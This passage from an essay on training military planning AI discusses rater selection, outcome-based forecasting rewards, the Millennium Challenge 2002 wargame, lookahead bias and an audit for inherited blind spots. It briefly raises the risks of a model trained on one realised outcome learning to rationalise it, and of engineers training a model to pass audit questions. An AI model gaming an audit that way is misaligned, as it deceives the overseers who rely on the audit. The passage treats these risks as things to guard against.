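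An army should avoid taking all its outside raters from one company or profession. It should also ask who gains if the model recommends a particular kind of plan. The model's supplier shouldn't choose the raters alone, especially if it also sells planning software or drones.

### Which outsiders?

Retired officers are the easiest to recruit. They understand the work, many have held clearances, and they no longer need promotion, so they may voice doubts they once kept to themselves. But the army selected, trained and promoted them, so they aren't strictly outside raters. They are likely to share the views that prevailed in the army when they left, and some now work for its contractors.

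Junior officers are also insiders, but they have passed through fewer promotion boards, so adding captains as raters would restore some of the disagreement that promotion removes. It wouldn't restore disagreement that the army's schools had already removed. Juniors aren't generally better judges. In the Canadian unit, senior analysts were somewhat better than junior ones at separating events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Captains and sergeants deserve preference as raters on tasks they have done recently and their seniors haven't, such as flying drones over a river.

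Allied officers look like the best general choice of outside rater. Different boards promoted them, they know how brigades work, and some may have recent experience of a kind of war that the army has only practised. But allies often attend the same colleges and use similar doctrine, and they can share a large mistake, as several countries' intelligence services did about Iraq's weapons. An officer from an army with a different history of river crossings would add more than one who had spent ten years on joint exercises with the colonels.

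Civilian scholars are more independent of the promotion system, though some depend on defence funding. A historian may know of twenty failed crossings that the colonels have never studied, but not how long it takes to move a bridging company in the dark. Scholars would be most useful in choosing the cases raters see and checking whether the panel's methods work. They would have much less authority than the civilian minister who pressed the RAF to favour fighters, since a scholar can't order an army to act on her advice.

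People who play the adversary in exercises have a different advantage because their job is to make the plan fail. But they are usually serving soldiers, and if the exercise rules forbid attacks on headquarters, they may have stopped thinking about such attacks. An army should let them ignore those rules when they judge plans, and ask them how they would destroy each crossing before asking which one they prefer.

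The research on outsiders does not support recruiting members of the public. Nearly two-thirds of the surveyed InnoCentive solvers had doctorates, and the raters in the grant experiment were all accomplished researchers. Most of the people who entered a field after a star scientist died were scientists from other fields. For a river crossing, equivalent outsiders would be a civil engineer who builds temporary bridges, a drone pilot or an allied sapper.

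An army could use such people much as firms use InnoCentive. It would show them the plan the colonels had chosen, with the secret details removed, and offer a prize for a way to defeat it. The colonels would then read the attacks without names or ranks and choose again, each working alone. They would probably find that most of the attacks wouldn't work, but they might also wrongly dismiss a good one, as the Bureau of Ordnance dismissed Sims's reports. An office outside their command should therefore keep every rejected attack and the colonels' reason for rejecting it.

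## Can tested results replace opinion as the training signal?

A file of rejected attacks becomes valuable once somebody finds out which ones would have worked. An army could apply the same idea to training a model, rewarding it for being right instead of for winning senior officers' approval. This is outcome-based training, and it works well when results are frequent, quick and hard to dispute. Most of a commander's hardest decisions don't produce results like that. For those decisions, an army will probably gain more by using the few results it has to audit a model trained on senior officers' judgment.

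### Scoring forecasts

The simplest outcome to train on is an event that either happens or doesn't. The model states a probability, the engineers find out what happened, and a formula turns the two into a reward, so nobody has to approve of the answer. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training a model this way with the Brier score. If p is the forecast, and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

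Brier score = (p − y)²

Lower scores are better, so the reward is the score with a minus sign in front.

Suppose a model gives a bridge a 70 percent chance of surviving its first hour. If the bridge survives, the score is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If the enemy destroys it, the score is 0.49. If bridges of this kind really do survive 70 percent of the time, the model will average 0.21 over many forecasts. A model that said 90 percent would average 0.25, and one that said 100 percent would average 0.30. When the true chance is q, the average score is

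(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part is luck, which no forecaster can remove. The first part is zero only when the forecast matches the true chance. A 15-point error adds 0.0225 to the average, no matter how many colonels make it.

The formula used to score forecasts affects how confident the model becomes. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) explains that a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one should produce an overconfident model. If bridges survive 70 percent of the time, the model gets the most reward by answering "survives" every time. The Brier score removes that incentive, but long training can still push forecasts towards 0 or 100 percent. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats such extremes as a sign that a model has stopped searching and reasoning properly, and suggests stopping training early.

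Training language models on real outcomes has substantially improved their forecasts. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized language model, only on how real events turned out. The model's Brier score improved by 27 percent, and its calibration error, the gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened, fell by half. The trained model also beat one from the same family with seven times as many parameters. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that poses questions about coming events and trains a model as the answers arrive. Forecasts on a fixed set of 500 questions improved over eight days of training.

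### AI forecasters in 2026

In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, still outperformed the best language model tested. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

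Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores in that comparison date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone. The company sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair. It doesn't apply to the forecasting site Metaculus, where people and AI systems compete in the same season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points.

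Good Judgment's other objection is that some AI forecasters may mostly be copying the prediction market, since an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. This objection matters more to an army, because no prediction market covers river crossings. The rankings are also weak evidence about training methods, because the leading system on ForecastBench combines several models with an elaborate search process. The before-and-after comparison by Turtel and colleagues is better evidence that training on outcomes works.

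Choosing between two crossing plans also requires forecasting what will happen if the brigade uses one site and what will happen if it uses four. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but lists conditional questions like these among the remaining challenges. They are also hard to train on, because the brigade carries out only one plan. *Narrow Decision Models* gives the example of a message sent to one unit. The result shows whether that unit was the right choice but not, if it wasn't, which unit would have been. Similarly, an army whose colonels always choose a single site will collect results only for single-site crossings.

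### Who decides the result of a wargame?

A wargame can supply the missing result, as the Naval War College's games did for carriers, because the same staff can play one plan and then another. But the outcomes are simulated, so rules, software or an umpire must decide, for example, whether a bridge falls. The American experiment Millennium Challenge 2002 shows how much can depend on those decisions.

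U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes an exercise that combined live manoeuvres with computer simulation and involved more than 13,500 service members. The command wanted to assess a concept called Rapid Decisive Operations. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, led the opposing side in an imaginary Gulf war set in 2007. Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015) reports that Van Riper struck first with missiles and explosive-laden speedboats and sank 19 American ships, including an aircraft carrier. The controllers then restored the fleet and continued the exercise.

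Van Riper set out his objections that August in a secret report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024. He complained that the controllers recorded only four ships destroyed, none of them a major warship, because they based the number on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue [American] JTF to continue the exercise". From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave instructions directly to his chief of staff. The controllers had his side switch on air-defence radars so that American strikes could find them. When the Americans lacked the strength to attack four defended islands, the controllers scripted a surrender on two. Van Riper concluded that the result had been "preordained" since at least 31 July, and that the event could count only as training.

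General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, gave the official explanation in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), a September press briefing. He agreed that the fleet had sunk but blamed the simulation. He said the live ships had to stay in permitted training lanes, and the software copied their positions, which put the simulated fleet within sight of an enemy shore. Controllers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because they kept firing at civilian traffic. Kernan defended the later restrictions by saying that he had transport aircraft for only 36 hours and couldn't let the enemy delay the landing. He denied that anyone had settled the result in advance.

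Kernan's explanation of the sinking is plausible but may be incomplete. Van Riper reports that a retired naval officer reassessed the damage after learning that the software had prevented American ships from shooting down air-launched missiles. In that reassessment, removing every hit by those missiles saved only one ship. Kernan's denial is much weaker. Zenko quotes an admission in the command's own final report that controllers had restricted the opposing side until "the end state was scripted".

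Neither result would be safe to train on. The sinking depended partly on where the software had put the ships, and the later American victory depended on the script. Engineers who saw only the final result would have rewarded a model for recommending the concept the command was testing.

They might well have seen only that. The Defense Science Board's *Phase I Report of the DSB Task Force on Joint Experimentation* (2003) reviewed the command's presentations of its results. The board couldn't tell how far the experiment had included threats to American access to the region, which was what Van Riper had attacked. It also complained that the presenters had mixed what happened with their judgments and opinions. An army that trains AI on wargames should therefore store the first result, every ruling that changed it and the reason for each change.

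Computer simulations need no umpire once they are running, and an army can repeat them thousands of times. But Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) point out in *AI Command and Staff* that simulations depend on their input data. If the software assumes that drones need an hour to find a bridge, and real drones need twenty minutes, every run will repeat the mistake. A model rewarded for winning under rules that protect headquarters will learn to leave its own headquarters in one place. The army could vary the doubtful assumptions between runs and let the opposing side's players choose some of them. Field trials would have to supply the real figures.

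### Replaying old decisions

An army could describe a past situation whose outcome is known, ask a model what to do, and compare the answer with what happened. But an ordinary language model has been trained on text that describes the outcome. If asked about fleets in 1941, it will recommend carriers because its training text covers how the Pacific war went. Researchers call this lookahead bias, and some now avoid it by training models only on text from before a chosen date.

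*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes one such model and surveys others, including Ranke-4B, a family of models that economic historians built with cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946. That period covers most of the argument over carriers. For recent decisions, there are models with yearly cutoffs, such as those in *DatedGPT* (2026).

Later knowledge can still leak in. Researchers can search a model's output for things it shouldn't know. One model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google", which had survived in the scanned pages. Researchers can also check that a model's knowledge stops at the cutoff by asking about events just before and after it. *A Language Model from 1913* notes that the stated and effective cutoffs differ even for modern models. If a model can look things up, its search tools need the same date limit, which the forecasting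 agents in *AlphaBet* (2026) have. Leakage is common enough that *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of forecasting studies, distrusts claims of superhuman accuracy based on questions that had already been resolved.

Another check is to run the same task with date-limited and ordinary models and measure how much better the ordinary one performs. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) did this for predicting stock returns from financial news and found only a modest lookahead bias, but cautions that the size of the bias depends on the model and the task. The bias would probably be larger for famous battles, which books describe thousands of times, than for one day's share prices.

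Date-limited models are also small. The largest of those with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024 has 4 billion parameters, so it might give a poor answer about fleet tactics simply because it reasons poorly. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats such a model's accuracy as a lower bound on what was predictable at the time. The training data for a model with a 1901 cutoff would also contain far more writing by established naval authorities than by William Sims. People can still choose test cases with hindsight, whatever the cutoff date.

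### Few wars, slow results and bad luck

The main obstacle for large decisions is the shortage of results. The officers described earlier overrated single-site crossings by 15 percentage points. Over 45 comparable crossings, luck alone would typically move the success rate by about 7 points, so a 15-point error would only just stand out. Few armies carry out 45 comparable opposed crossings in a generation, and the drones would have changed before an army reached that number.

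A single result is even weaker evidence of a plan's quality, because a sound plan with a 70 percent chance of success fails three times in ten, and a reckless plan sometimes works. Xu (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, notes that a forecast of 70 percent can be tested only across many cases, and that rewarding a model for one realised outcome can teach it to rationalise that outcome. If a freak flood destroyed a well-planned bridge, the model might learn to give reasons why the plan was bad. Colonels also rationalise outcomes, but they might remember that a flood caused the failure.

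An army can get more results by dividing the decision into parts it can forecast, such as how many minutes the engineers will need, when the first drone will find the site, and how many trucks will cross in an hour. One exercise could test dozens of these forecasts in a week, and the model could learn from the results instead of from colonels' impressions. The colonels' picks would still be needed for trade-offs, such as how much risk to accept for a faster crossing, because no measurement can settle those. Surprise and morale may get too little weight because they are hard to count, so somebody should check the assembled plan as well as its parts.

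### An audit for inherited blind spots

An army with too few tested results to train a model on can still use those results to check a model trained on its colonels' preferences. The check would need forecasts that exercises will soon prove right or wrong, old disputes whose answers are now known, and a copy of the model from before preference training.

Auditors would find the forecasts by putting many questions to colonels and to qualified outsiders, such as allied engineers and drone pilots. Neither group would see the other's answers. The auditors would keep the topics on which the groups differ most, plus some on which they agree. Before the exercises, both versions of the model would answer the same questions several times, in different wordings. The table shows invented averages for four topics, with 40 questions on each.

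| Event | Colonels | Outsiders | Model before training | Model after training | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brigade runs short of fuel | 30% | 50% | 50% | 33% | 30% |
| The headquarters stays hidden for a day | 85% | 30% | 45% | 80% | 25% |
| The bridge survives an hour of drone attack | 80% | 45% | 80% | 80% | 45% |
| The approach road stays passable in rain | 70% | 70% | 50% | 68% | 40% |

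The model learned something true about fuel from the colonels, but it also learned their mistake about headquarters. Training moved its headquarters forecasts towards the colonels' belief and away from both the outsiders' view and the facts. If every forecast had equalled the average, its Brier score would have worsened from about 0.23 to 0.49. The model was just as wrong about bridges before training, so the colonels' picks only failed to correct that error. It did learn an error about roads from the colonels, but the outsiders made the same one, so different raters wouldn't have helped.

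Showing that a model inherited a blind spot therefore requires four findings: the model moved towards the seniors' answer during training, results contradicted that answer, qualified outsiders were closer to the truth, and the institution had never properly tested the belief. The model should also have moved this way on many questions about the same belief, since one bad forecast could be an accident. To check whether the colonels' picks caused the shift, engineers could train another copy of the model on outsiders' picks between the same pairs of plans. If that copy moved just as far towards the seniors' answer, the cause was probably something in the plans themselves.

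Forecasts can't reveal a danger that nobody thought to ask about. Wilcox and Metcalf describe an Army War College exercise in July 2025 in which students planned a response to a Chinese cyberattack. The students left out Taiwan, and the language model they were using didn't mention it either. Auditors should also ask both versions an open question, such as what could ruin this plan. If the earlier version mentions drones in 30 of 50 answers and the later one in 4, training has made the model less likely to warn about them.

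Auditors could set the old disputes in invented armies, change the details, and discard any cases the model still recognises. The set should include continuous-aim firing, where the reformers were right, and Britain's nearly all-tank brigades, where they were wrong. Otherwise a model could pass by approving every new idea. A model should also get credit for asking for a proper trial.

The auditors shouldn't work for the headquarters that owns the model. They should set the questions and the pass mark before training begins, and keep the questions from the engineers, who could otherwise train the model to pass. Their findings should go to someone with the power to delay the model's release. Zenko writes that Van Riper gave six copies of his report to senior leaders at Joint Forces Command and never received feedback.
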